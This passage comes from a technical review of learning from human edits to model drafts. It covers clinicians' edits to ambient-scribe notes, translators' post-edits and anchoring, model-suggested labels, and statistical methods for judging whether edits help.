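Clinicians also differ greatly in how much they edit. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, compared 71,173 sections of drafted notes with their final versions. They sorted 207 clinicians into 175 moderate editors, 28 heavy editors and 4 who accepted every draft unchanged. The heavy editors cut an average of 133 everyday terms, such as "pills", per section, and the moderate editors cut 16.5. If every clinician had contributed the same number of sections, the heavy editors, 14% of the group, would have removed more than half of the terms cut. A model trained on everyone's edits could therefore learn the habits of a small minority.

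Cho and colleagues conclude that specialty norms don't explain these differences, because the mix of editors didn't vary significantly between specialties. But the *p*-value was 0.083, not far from the usual threshold of 0.05, so specialty may still have some effect.

### A method that trusts every edit

An early method for training on clinicians' edits took all of them to be correct. Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023), in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, used 215 drafted notes from 10 physicians, which the physicians or their scribes had corrected in the course of their work. Their method, sequence alignment (un)likelihood training (SALT), lines up the draft with the edited note to find which words the editor kept, deleted or added. Without its weights, the loss is roughly

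$$L = -\sum_{t \in \text{deleted}} \log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big) - \sum_{t \in \text{kept}} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y'_t \mid x, y'_{<t})$$

The first sum covers the draft words that the editor deleted, and it falls as the model gives those words lower probability. A deleted word with a probability of 0.8 adds 1.6 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 0.1. The second sum covers the draft words that the editor kept. The third covers the whole edited note and is the only one that ordinary SFT uses.

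In the knee example, SALT would make "left" less likely and "right" more likely, which is what the developer wants. It would also make "mild swelling" more likely.

Yao and colleagues trained a small model with SALT and with SFT, then measured how closely its notes matched the edited ones. SALT scored 58.4 on shared words and SFT 57.8. On shared medical concepts, SALT scored 62.1 and SFT 61.0. The margins of error overlap for both measures. In a separate test with GPT-2, SALT scored 39.4 on shared words, SFT 38.1, and DPO 37.9 or 37.2, depending on its settings.

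None of these scores can detect the problem with the swelling, because they rise when a model matches what the editor wrote, whether or not the model had any basis for it. If doctors usually add "mild swelling" to notes about knees, a model that invents it will often score higher. Some of the test notes probably came from physicians whose edits were in the training data, so copying a physician's personal habits could also have raised the scores.

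The model's narrow input makes ungrounded edits more likely. Yao and colleagues' system divided each conversation into small groups of related remarks, and the model summarized one group at a time. If an editor added something the patient had said elsewhere in the visit, the model's input didn't support the edit, even though the recording did.

Yao and colleagues recognized part of the difficulty in their ethics statement. They wrote that developers need to separate error corrections from personal preferences, and suggested using the preferences to train personalized models.

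### Sorting the edits before training

In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) classify edits and undo the unsuitable ones before training. They first divide the changes to a note into "atomic edits", each the smallest change made for a single reason. A language model, the "edit tagger", then classifies each atomic edit in three ways.

An edit is clinical if it changes the medical content, by correcting an error, adding something missing, removing unnecessary detail, making a statement more specific or changing how certain it sounds. Other edits change only the layout or style. The tagger then marks each clinical edit as grounded or ungrounded. It also marks every edit as general ("global" in Jeong and colleagues' terms) if most clinicians would make it, or personal if it reflects the preferences of one clinician or a small group. Style edits are usually personal, but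 some clinical edits are too, such as those of a doctor who hedges more than colleagues do.

The edits to the knee note would come out like this:

| Edit | Clinical? | Grounded? | General or personal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "left" becomes "right" | Yes | Yes | General |
| Adds "worse on stairs" | Yes | Yes | General |
| Adds "Mild swelling on exam" | Yes | No | General |
| "Patient" becomes "Pt" | No | Not assessed | Personal |

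The next step is to revert the unwanted edits in a copy of the note. A model removes what the clinician added, puts back what the clinician deleted, or restores the draft's wording where the clinician changed it. Reverting the ungrounded edit leaves "Pt has had right knee pain for two weeks, worse on stairs. Takes ibuprofen." Reverting the personal edit as well changes "Pt" back to "Patient". The patient's real record is not changed, so it still mentions the swelling.

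Reverting an edit can restore an error when the clinician replaced one detail with another. Suppose the draft contained a made-up ibuprofen dose of 400 mg and the doctor corrected it to 600 mg from the chart. Because the transcript doesn't mention 600 mg, the filter would probably put 400 mg back, and the model would train on its own error. Deleting the dose would be safer.

Jeong and colleagues looked for ungrounded edits in the assessment and plan sections of notes from 30,000 real encounters, taken from an ambient scribe and covering more than 50 specialties. The tagger found such edits in 57% of the notes. One of the researchers reviewed a random 20 of those and confirmed 80%, which gives an estimated rate of 45.6% (0.57 × 0.80).

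That figure is rough because it relies on a review of only 20 notes. The true share of correct flags could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, which puts the estimate between 33% and 52% of notes. The real figure could also be higher, because the calculation leaves out any ungrounded edits that the tagger missed. A note counts if it has at least one ungrounded edit, so the estimate doesn't show what share of all edits are ungrounded. Even at the low end, a third of notes would have an ungrounded edit, which is too many for a developer to ignore.

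### Training on raw and filtered edits

Real clinicians' edits are confidential, so Jeong and colleagues simulated them using MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records available to researchers. Three small models, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, drafted summaries of patients' hospital stays from the notes written before discharge. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the content, and then the style, of the summary that the patient's real clinician had written. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of these simulated edits and judged all of them reasonable.

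The researchers trained each model by SFT on the edited versions of its own drafts. The table shows the effect of training on the edits with none reverted. Agreement measures how well the medical terms in a model's summary match those in the clinician's, on a scale from 0 to 1. For this comparison, the researchers removed from the clinicians' summaries anything the earlier notes didn't support. Accuracy measures how faithful a summary is to those notes, on a scale from 1 to 5.

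| Model | Agreement, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.229 → 0.359 | 2.32 → 2.14 |
| Qwen | 0.253 → 0.380 | 3.39 → 1.94 |
| Llama | 0.290 → 0.363 | 2.92 → 1.95 |

Agreement rose by 0.130, 0.127 and 0.073 for the three models, but accuracy and two other measures of how well the notes supported the summaries fell for all of them. A developer who checked only how closely the summaries resembled a clinician's would have concluded that the training had worked.

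When the ungrounded edits were reverted first, two of the models kept nearly all of the gain. Gemma's agreement reached 0.355, and its accuracy rose to about 3.16, well above its original score. Qwen's agreement reached 0.371, and its accuracy was about 3.32, close to its original score. Llama's agreement also generally improved, with little or no loss of accuracy.

The researchers instructed the untrained models to be concise and to include only details that the notes supported, but they didn't give the trained models these instructions. This difference could explain part of the fall in accuracy after training on raw edits. It could also explain part of the rise in agreement, since Qwen's summaries grew from 109 words to 280 on average and longer summaries cover more terms. It can't explain the difference between raw and filtered edits, because neither group of trained models had the instructions.

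The researchers also trained Qwen after reverting only some of the ungrounded edits that the tagger had found:

| Ungrounded edits reverted | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.380 | 1.94 |
| 30% | 0.382 | 2.21 |
| 50% | 0.372 | 2.40 |
| 75% | 0.376 | 2.72 |
| 100% | 0.371 | 3.32 |

This is the best evidence that the ungrounded edits caused the harm, since accuracy rose with each step while agreement barely changed. Jeong and colleagues correctly infer that filtering is still worthwhile if the tagger misses some edits, but reverting the last quarter raised accuracy by 0.60, more than the 0.46 gained from reverting the first half. A developer who misses a few ungrounded edits could therefore lose much of the benefit.

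Editing itself doesn't seem to be the cause, because accuracy and the two related measures fell for all three models when the researchers trained them on summaries that clinicians had written from scratch. The problem comes from training on text by people who have information the model lacks, so a developer wouldn't avoid it by asking clinicians to write the answers themselves.

### How reliable the filters are

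Nurse practitioners also checked the models' summaries for 10 hospital stays. Three of them compared each trained model's summary with the untrained model's and judged which one the patient's earlier notes supported better.

| Training data | Trained model better | About equal | Trained model worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw edits | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Ungrounded edits reverted | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Ungrounded and personal edits reverted | 5 | 1 | 4 |

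With only ten stays, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would happen about 11% of the time even if training on raw edits made no difference. But the result agrees with the automatic scores, and the judges had relevant experience. They assessed only whether the notes supported the summaries, not which summary would be more useful.

The case for reverting personal edits is much weaker. With that filter added, the nurse practitioners found the trained model better in five cases and worse in four. The tagger's errors may explain this result. On a sample of 25 edits, its labels of "personal" or "general" matched the nurse practitioners' labels only 52% of the time. That is about as accurate as random guessing, because the researchers had chosen the sample so that the tagger's labels were split almost evenly. The nurse practitioners themselves were unanimous on only 64% of these edits, which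 suggests that the distinction is hard to draw.

The second filter gave Qwen and Llama their best scores for staying faithful to the notes but reduced their agreement with the clinicians' summaries. Faithfulness may have improved partly because the summaries got shorter, since a shorter summary has less room for unsupported claims. Qwen's summaries averaged 220 words with only the first filter and 177 with both.

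The tagger was better at the other two distinctions. It agreed with the experts on whether an edit was clinical 75% of the time, and on whether it was grounded 75% to 80% of the time.

GPT-5.5 wrote the edits and also tagged them, which may have made them easier to classify. When Claude Opus 4.8 did the tagging and filtering instead, Qwen's accuracy recovered only to about 2.85, compared with 3.32 with GPT-5.5 and 3.39 before any training. Filtering still helped a good deal, but a developer working with real clinicians' edits should probably expect a result closer to 2.85.

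### Simulated editors and real ones

The simulated clinician could see the whole summary a clinician had written and added whatever the draft lacked, so Qwen's drafts grew from 107 words to 305 on average. Real clinicians in other studies, by contrast, mostly seem to cut text. In Cho and colleagues' data, everyday terms and medical terms both fell by nearly 30% between the draft and the final note, and clinicians complained in interviews that the drafts were too long. The edits that Yao and colleagues collected changed only about 6% of the text.

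These were mostly notes on office visits, which differ from summaries of hospital stays. But if real clinicians add less than the simulated edits did, their raw edits may also do less damage, and filtering would matter less. Some edits may also look ungrounded only because MIMIC-III is missing a note the clinicians had read, which could exaggerate the problem.

*Actionable Feedback* has six authors, five of whom list an affiliation with Abridge, which has a commercial interest in learning from its customers' edits. Outsiders can't check the 45% estimate, because the 30,000 encounters are private. The training experiments are easier to check, since they use records that other researchers can obtain.

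Ungrounded edits may still show a company what information its model lacks. Several clinicians in the interviews wanted the scribe to be able to read the patient's chart. If clinicians keep adding doses from the chart, the company could give the model access to it, and the same edits would then be grounded and safe to train on.

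## Translators and labelers who start from a machine draft

When a doctor corrects one dose in a machine-drafted note and signs it, a developer who trains on the note treats the unchanged words as approved. But the doctor may have overlooked an error or decided that a clumsy sentence was good enough. People's judgments tend to stay close to a starting value or draft they have seen, which psychologists call anchoring.

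Translators provide much of the evidence on how anchoring affects edited text. Many now correct machine translations, a task called post-editing, instead of translating from scratch, so researchers can compare the two kinds of translation.

### Errors that translators miss

*Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) counts what translators and experts in natural language processing did with machine translations of specialized texts:

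| What the editor did | Experts | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected an error | 255 | 194 |
| Changed an error, but not correctly | 30 | 33 |
| Left an error unchanged | 68 | 131 |
| Replaced correct wording with other correct wording | 99 | 49 |
| Made correct wording wrong | 33 | 26 |

The experts corrected 72% of the machine's errors and the translators 54%. Both groups corrected more than seven errors for each one they introduced, so the texts improved. But machine errors that the editor hadn't touched made up 52% of the errors remaining in the experts' versions and 69% in the translators'. Subject knowledge may explain part of the difference between the groups, since a fluent mistranslation of a technical term looks fine to anyone who doesn't know the term.

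Changing correct wording was risky. The experts made it wrong in 33 of 132 cases and the translators in 26 of 75.

An unchanged draft is hard to interpret. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues used two public datasets in which translators had left 6% of the German drafts and 57% of the Russian ones unchanged. The Russian drafts may have been better, since they came from Microsoft's own system and concerned its Office software, but the translators may also have been less thorough. *DivEMT* (2022), a study of post-editing in several languages, reports that the amount of editing correlated poorly with automatic scores of the drafts' quality.

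### Traces of the draft

If translators anchor on a draft, their finished text should resemble machine translation more than a translation from scratch does. Toral (2019) tested this in *Post-editese* on three datasets with four measures.

The first is variety of vocabulary, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The second is the share of words that carry content, such as nouns and verbs. The third is how much a translated sentence differs in length from its source. The fourth measures grammar. Toral trained one small language model on sequences of word classes (noun, verb, adjective and so on) in the source language and another on sequences in the target language, then calculated

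$$D = \text{PPL}_{\text{source}} - \text{PPL}_{\text{target}}$$

Each term is the translation's perplexity under one of the two models. A low *D* means that the word order still resembles that of the source language. The table shows how post-edited translations differed from translations written from scratch:

| Measure | Range over six comparisons | Chinese to English only |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary | −1.2% to −4.8% | −4.8% |
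| Share of content words | −0.5% to −4.3% | −0.5% |
| Difference in length from the source | −38.5% to +6.7% | −9.9% |
| Grammatical distance from the source language (*D*) | −2.0% to −13.8% | −3.3% |

Nearly all the differences are in the same direction, but most are small, and two of the datasets have serious flaws. In one, the news articles were originally in Czech, and the people translating from scratch didn't work from the same text as the post-editors. In the other, professionals did the post-editing, but the people translating from scratch could be volunteers. The Chinese-to-English dataset gives the fairest comparison, because professionals produced both versions from the same original text, though it has only 1,000 sentences.

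The machine translations had the least varied vocabulary. In the five comparisons where Toral could measure the machine drafts that translators had edited, the editors closed between 30% and 81% of the gap in variety between those drafts and translations written from scratch.

An earlier study by Daems and colleagues, which Toral summarizes, found no such traces. Translation students couldn't tell which Dutch news translations were post-edited, and neither could a classifier that used 55 linguistic features. The two studies can both be right, because a difference of a few percent across hundreds of sentences may be too small to identify any one text. A smaller vocabulary also isn't always a fault, since a manual should use the same word for the same part every time.

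A larger dataset also suggests anchoring. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda et al., 2026) compared 24,220 Hindi post-edits from Amazon's translation service with the old system's drafts and with new translations by a stronger model, GPT-OSS 120B. The post-edit was closer to the old draft in 55% of cases and closer to the new translation in 24%, with the rest tied. This comparison doesn't include translations from scratch, though, so people's wording might have been closer to the old system's even if they had never seen its drafts.

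### Training on post-edits

Berger and colleagues tested whether a model learns more from a post-edit when it also sees the draft. They trained Tower-Base, a multilingual language model, on 7,000 post-edits from English to German and separately on 9,290 from English to Russian. One method was SFT on the post-edits. Another, identity preference optimization (IPO), ranks the post-edit above the draft with the loss

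$$L_{\text{IPO}}(\theta) = \left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The two logarithms are the same as in DPO. DPO always rewards a wider gap between them, but IPO aims for a fixed gap, which is 5 when β is 0.1. Berger and colleagues chose it because every pair has the same certain ranking, which gives DPO no reason to stop. They also added the SFT and IPO losses together, and tried both forms of ranking on a model that had already gone through SFT. The table shows scores from XCOMET-XXL, a model that rates translations, where higher is better:

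| Translation | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Draft by the old system | 94.5 | 91.4 |
| Human post-edit | 97.0 | 93.8 |
| Tower-Base before training | 94.8 | 65.1 |
| SFT | 97.0 | 93.6 |
| IPO | 97.2 | 72.9 |
| SFT and IPO losses added | 97.5 | 93.7 |
| SFT, then IPO | 97.5 | 94.4 |
| SFT, then both losses | 97.6 | 94.8 |

SFT brought the model's translations roughly to the level of the post-edits. Training the model to rank the post-edit above the draft then added 0.6 points in German and 1.2 in Russian, enough to beat the post-edits. Ranking alone did badly in Russian because the model without SFT often translated its instructions instead of the text, and neither the draft nor the post-edit was a likely output.

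The model's probabilities help explain why the drafts were useful. SFT on the post-edits also made the drafts more likely, although the model never trained on them, because the two texts share most of their words. In Russian, the probability of the drafts rose more than that of the post-edits. Before training, the model gave the post-edit the higher probability in 59.5% of the Russian test pairs. This share did not change significantly after SFT (57.2%), but it rose to 68.4% after SFT followed by both losses. Imitating a post-edit therefore also teaches a model to write like the system that produced the draft, and ranking partly corrects this.

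No human judges read the translations. Berger and colleagues also used a smaller version of XCOMET to decide when to stop training, which may have favored models that score well on this kind of metric. But SFT followed by ranking also scored higher than SFT alone in both languages on MetricX, a separate metric.

Post-edits can also go out of date. Dhaipule and colleagues had post-edits of an old system's drafts and wanted to improve GPT-OSS 120B, which already translated better than most of those post-edits. For Hindi, they kept only edits that modernized the style or fixed punctuation, areas where the new model was still weak. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then checked the trained models' translations in seven ways, including accuracy, fluency and style. The table shows the change in the share of passages that passed every check, along with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation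 shares with a reference, here the post-edit:

| Training | Change in pass rate (percentage points) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37.4 |
| SFT | +1.8 | 45.8 |
| DPO | −0.4 | 39.1 |
| StalePO | +14.9 | 36.4 |

StalePO starts from APO-down, the loss that makes both texts less likely but lowers the original's probability more. It adds a penalty if the model's own earlier translation becomes less likely, and it limits how far the probabilities can move at each word. The model can then learn what the editors disliked without imitating what they wrote.

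BLEU ranked SFT first among these models and StalePO last. Models lost BLEU points where they followed the style guide and the post-edits didn't. For example, the guide called for the English word "enter" in Hindi letters, but the post-edits kept the old system's formal Hindi word.

Professional translators checked 2,000 passages and found a similar gain of 13.8 points, so the improvement doesn't depend on Claude's judgment. However, the share of passages that passed the accuracy check fell by 3.5 points according to the translators and by 5.4 according to Claude. Amazon withheld the original pass rates, so outsiders can't tell how good the model was to begin with. On unfiltered Turkish post-edits, StalePO's gain was only 4.6 points.

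### Human references that lose to machines

If machine drafts leave traces in edited translations, a developer might prefer to train on translations that people write from scratch. These have long been the standard references for training and testing. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues challenged that standard in *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024) after finding that human references often scored below translations by strong models. They compared each reference with translations by GPT-4 and by ALMA, a smaller translation model, and used automatic scorers to pick the best, so a human reference could become the rejected text in a preference pair.

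Automatic scorers may favor machine prose, so human judgments are better evidence. The main source is WMT, an annual conference that compares translation systems and has annotators judge a human reference translation alongside the systems' output. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reviewed the WMT evaluations in which annotators marked errors in the most detail. The human reference ranked first for five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023 but for none of three in 2024. Annotators marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of the reference passages, depending on the language pair.

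WMT's broader results are less one-sided. WMT groups translations into clusters of similar quality, so a human reference can share first place. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the human reference was in the top cluster for 7 of 11 language pairs. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), the figure was 6 of 15.

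The 2025 results varied widely by language. The human reference in Icelandic was alone in the top cluster, 20 points ahead of the best machine, Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the one in Serbian was in the fourth cluster. Some of this variation reflects the agency, because different agencies translated into different languages. For Czech speech, the human translators worked from corrected transcripts, while the machines received automatic ones with errors. Even so, the human translations into German and Ukrainian finished only in the second cluster.

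The same evaluation confirms that automatic scores can mislead. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system built on a Tencent model, came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except one, but human judges ranked it considerably lower.

For 2026, WMT planned to encourage translators to post-edit when preparing references and to have no human reference for many language pairs. According to a companion task page (WMT, 2026), any references would be machine translations post-edited by people, selected by a program, or both. *In the Blind* (2026), which describes how researchers selected such references, reports that 99% came directly from models and 1% from post-editing. The selected translations had an average error score of 4.0 on MetricX, compared with 4.5 for post-edited versions. This is weak evidence that editing made them worse, because the researchers had used MetricX to make the selection,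 and scores in this range are a poor guide to which translation is better.

Anchoring affects tests that use post-edited references, because a system that resembles the one behind the draft will match the reference more closely, as SFT did with Amazon's old post-edits. The scorers may also miss errors in a reference. When Kim and colleagues replaced names in references with other names, chrF, a scorer that counts matching characters, gave the translation a higher score against the altered reference 98% of the time, and even MetricX did so 23% of the time.

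### Labels suggested by a model

Anchoring is easier to measure with labels than with translations, because researchers can count how often people accept a suggestion. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowd workers label passages from community conversations. The main dataset had 200 passages from discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, with 20 possible labels for themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labeled each passage, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

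One group of labelers saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's labels as plain text, as text that said they came from an AI, or already highlighted on the form. Without suggestions, majorities chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, they chose 81% to 87%, depending on the format.

The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show. Annotators working alone found four passages in which someone based a vaccination decision on data, while those who saw GPT-4's labels as text found 19. A health department reading the two sets of results could draw different conclusions about what persuades people to get vaccinated.

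To measure the models' accuracy, Schroeder and colleagues used the F1 score, which for one label is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{passages labeled by both}}{\text{passages labeled by the model} + \text{passages labeled by people}}$$

If the model applies a label to 20 passages and people working alone apply it to 10, with 8 passages in common, the model's score is 16/30, or 0.53. If people instead see the model's suggestions, accept 16 of the 20 and add none, the score rises to 32/36, or 0.89, although the model's labels haven't changed. In the experiment, GPT-4's average score was 0.47 against labels from people working alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. In a similar test with Llama 3.1 70B, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

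The suggestions may have corrected some human mistakes, because the task was subjective and people working alone often disagreed. But better labels can still exaggerate a model's accuracy. Let *p* again be the share of the model's answers that are right, here yes-or-no labels, and *f* and *b* a reviewer's chances of fixing a wrong one and breaking a right one. If the developer tests the model against the reviewed labels, its measured accuracy will be

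$$p(1-b) + (1-p)(1-f)$$

Suppose 70% of the model's labels are right and reviewers fix 40% of the wrong ones without breaking any. Review raises the share of correct labels to 82%. But the model scores 88% when tested against the reviewed labels, because every error the reviewers missed counts as a correct answer.

Common quality checks wouldn't reveal the problem. Only 8% of GPT-4's labels were chosen by all five annotators when they worked without suggestions, compared with 38% when the form highlighted those labels. This agreement came partly from showing everyone the same suggestion, but developers often take agreement as a sign of reliable data. The annotators also didn't seem careless. They failed 11.6% of the simple test questions overall, with no significant difference between groups, and those with suggestions mostly felt more confident in their answers.

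Schroeder and colleagues caution that specialists might resist suggestions better than crowd workers. Community workers in New York had already labeled conversations from the same project. Comparing both sets of crowd labels with theirs could help show how much of the shift was improvement.

### When a draft is worth using

Drafts are usually justified as a way to save time and prevent errors. Toral cites numerous studies in which post-editing made translators notably faster. Suggested labels showed no sign of saving time in New York's dataset, where annotators took 54 seconds per passage without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them, although some of the extra time went on a question about whether the suggestions were helpful. The difference makes sense, because a draft saves a translator a lot of typing, whereas a suggested label saves a click and adds something to read. In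 *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, people who wanted to keep editing AI drafts tended to give more weight to efficiency and reliability than those who preferred to write alone.

The second part has better support. Toral reports that in most earlier comparisons, post-edited translations had no more errors than translations written from scratch. Readers' preferences were mixed. In a 2009 study of a software manual, readers rated post-edited text higher for accuracy but lower for style, and they chose the translation from scratch as their favorite 63% of the time. In a 2013 study of Wikipedia articles in Arabic, French and German, judges preferred the post-edited versions in all three languages. Machine translation has improved greatly since then, which strengthens the case for starting from a draft.

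How accurate a draft must be to improve the result depends on how accurately people work without one. Suppose people working from scratch get 10% of items wrong, while reviewers fix 54% of a draft's errors, as the translators of specialized texts did, and introduce errors into 1% of the correct items. If the draft is 70% correct, 14.5% of items will be wrong after review, which is worse than starting from scratch. If the draft is 95% correct, only about 3% will be wrong.

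But the errors that remain are more likely to be shared by several labelers. Five people who label a passage independently will often make different mistakes, which a majority vote can remove. If all five see the same wrong suggestion, they may all accept it, and a model trained on the result will learn its own mistake again. A developer can reasonably use reviewed drafts for much of the training data if the drafts are good, but the labels used to test the model should come from people who haven't seen its answers.

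## How to score each edit against the unedited output

A company can calculate a planner's forecast value added, meaning how much the planner's changes improve the software's forecast, by storing both forecasts and later comparing them with actual sales. A team that edits model outputs can also store the original drafts, but no later event reveals the right answer. The team therefore has to judge whether the edited version is better in other ways, all of which can mislead.

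### The record to keep

The table shows what a team should store for each edit, using the library example.

| What to store | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and everything else the model could see | The posted opening hours | Checking whether the edit is grounded |
| Original output, *y* | "The library closes at 6 on Saturday." | The baseline |
| Edited output, *y'* | "The library closes at 4 on Saturday." | The version to score |
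| Annotator | A code, such as A07 | Finding out whose edits help |
| Stated reason | Wrong closing time | Checking the edit against its purpose |
| Time spent | 40 seconds | Comparing the benefit with the cost |
| Size of change | 1 word of 7 | Separating small edits from large ones |

The team should also keep the outputs that annotators read and left unchanged. Without them, the team can count the errors annotators introduced but not the ones they missed. The team should record whether each output was chosen for review at random or because someone had flagged it as poor.

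Reasons for edits are easiest to analyze if annotators choose from a short list. Chakrabarty and colleagues gave their writers seven categories and an "other" option, which the writers used for only 10 of 8,035 edits. Their software also logged every change in order, so they could study single edits as well as finished paragraphs. But a stated reason doesn't show that an edit was right. Fildes and Goodwin heard forecasters explain a rise in sales by saying customers had stocked up before a price increase. The same forecasters blamed high interest rates for customers not doing so the year before.

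Edit distance is a crude measure of an edit's size, as the library example showed. Chakrabarty and colleagues also used a program to score how closely each edited passage matched the original in meaning. By their cutoff, 70% of the edits that weren't deletions kept the meaning, but they admit the cutoff was fairly arbitrary. A team could instead ask annotators to mark whether they changed any facts.

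### Substitutes for an outcome

For most text, the best substitute is a blind comparison. People who didn't edit the output see both versions in random order and choose the better one, as the writers did for LAMP. Judges should compare only a few versions at a time. Chakrabarty and colleagues first asked judges to rank four paragraphs, but cut the number to three because judges struggled to separate second place from third.

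In code and mathematics, automatic tests can often check both versions. The value added is then the number of outputs the edits fixed minus the number they broke, divided by the number of edits.

A third person can also check facts by listing every statement the edit added, changed or removed and looking for support for each one in the model's inputs. A blind comparison can't replace this check, because a judge may well prefer a version that contains a plausible but made-up claim. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that clinical answers that won comparisons were longer and tended to do worse on the criteria most important for safety.

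These methods all assess the text. To find out whether the edits improve a model, the team has to train one model on *y* and another on *y'*.

### What 200 edits can show

Suppose judges compare 200 edits with their originals, must choose one version each time, and prefer the edit in 112 cases, or 56%. The usual 95% interval is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}} = 0.56 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.56 \times 0.44}{200}} = 0.56 \pm 0.07$$

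Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed share and *n* is the number of edits. The interval runs from about 49% to 63%. It includes 50%, the expected result if edits made no difference, as well as higher rates, so this sample can't establish a benefit or rule one out.

To plan a larger study, the team chooses its power, the chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For 80% power, the number of edits it needs is

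$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

where *p* is the true share of edits that judges would prefer.

| True share preferred | Edits needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 56% | about 540 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 75% | about 30 |

A few dozen comparisons would be enough to detect a benefit as large as the one in LAMP. Detecting a slight benefit could take thousands, and the team might then ask whether such a small improvement is worth paying for.

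The formula assumes every comparison is independent. Three verdicts on each of 200 edits don't count as 600 independent comparisons, and edits by the same person tend to succeed or fail together. If ten annotators each make 54 edits, and the correlation between the results of any two edits by one annotator is only 0.02, the variance is 1 + 53 × 0.02, or about 2.1 times as large as the formula assumes. The 540 edits then carry about as much information as 260 independent ones. Recruiting more annotators would help more than collecting extra edits from the same ten. When analyzing the results, the team can resample whole annotators instead of single comparisons, as *JudgmentBench* (2026) did in its study of how people judge quality.

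Forcing judges to choose also adds noise. Suppose they saw no real difference in 100 of the 200 pairs and split 50 to 50, but preferred the edit by 62 to 38 in the rest, giving the same 112 to 88 overall. If they could have called the first 100 pairs ties, the edits' lead would still be 12 points (24 more wins than losses in 200 pairs), but its interval would shrink from between −2 and 26 points to between 2 and 22. That interval excludes zero, so the same opinions would now show a benefit. The drawback of allowing ties is that a tired judge can call everything a tie.

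Running the same automatic tests before and after each edit gives a fairly precise estimate of the gain, because most edits leave the result unchanged. If 200 edits fix 30 programs and break 10, the pass rate rises by 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 16.

### Why small groups mislead

The next step is to see whose edits help, which is where small samples mislead the most. Suppose the 200 edits came from ten equally good annotators who made 20 each, all with a true win rate of 56%. By chance alone, the highest score among them will average about 73% and the lowest about 39%. There is a 70% chance that at least one annotator will win 8 or fewer of their 20 comparisons, and a manager who dismissed that person would be doing so because of bad luck, not worse editing.

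Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how misleading such selection can be. They had language models rewrite their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a set of test items. With 16 items, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on 600 unused items. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

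A standard correction is to pull each person's score toward the average. The share of an annotator's lead that is likely to be real is

$$h^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

where *s* is the spread of the annotators' true rates and *e* is the noise in each measured rate. With 20 edits each, *e* is about 11 points. If *s* is 5 points, only 0.17 of the lead is real, and the best estimate for the annotator who scored 73% is 59%. With 200 edits each, the share rises to about 0.67. The team has to estimate *s* from its own data, which is hard with few annotators.

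Splitting the edits by size causes a similar problem. If judges prefer 52 of the 100 smallest edits and 60 of the 100 largest, the 8-point difference has an interval from about −6 to 22. The forecasting studies give a reason to expect large changes to do better, so this split is worth planning in advance. But a team that also splits by topic, length, day of the week and stated reason will almost certainly find a difference that looks important. It should treat any such finding as a guess and test it on new edits.

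### Judges who overrode an algorithm

With enough cases, scoring individuals can reveal real differences in skill. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 bail judges, who decide whether to release defendants before trial. The judges handled 37,855 cases in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The judges could override it, and did so in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention.

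The law allowed these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest after release. That gave the researchers a single outcome to measure, but they could observe it only for defendants the judges released. If the algorithm would have released someone the judge detained, nobody knows what that person would have done. Depending on the assumptions about these missing outcomes, between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

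The researchers got around this because the court assigned judges to cases almost at random within each shift, so the judges saw similar defendants. Among defendants below a given risk score, some judges released nearly everyone, and their results come close to showing how the whole group would behave. For each risk score, the researchers plotted the judges' misconduct rates against their release rates, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This told them how much misconduct the algorithm would have allowed if it had released everyone up to that score. They then calculated

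$$\Delta M_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

The first term on the right is the misconduct rate among the defendants judge *j* released. The second is the estimated rate if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. Holding that share fixed separates the judge's skill from leniency.

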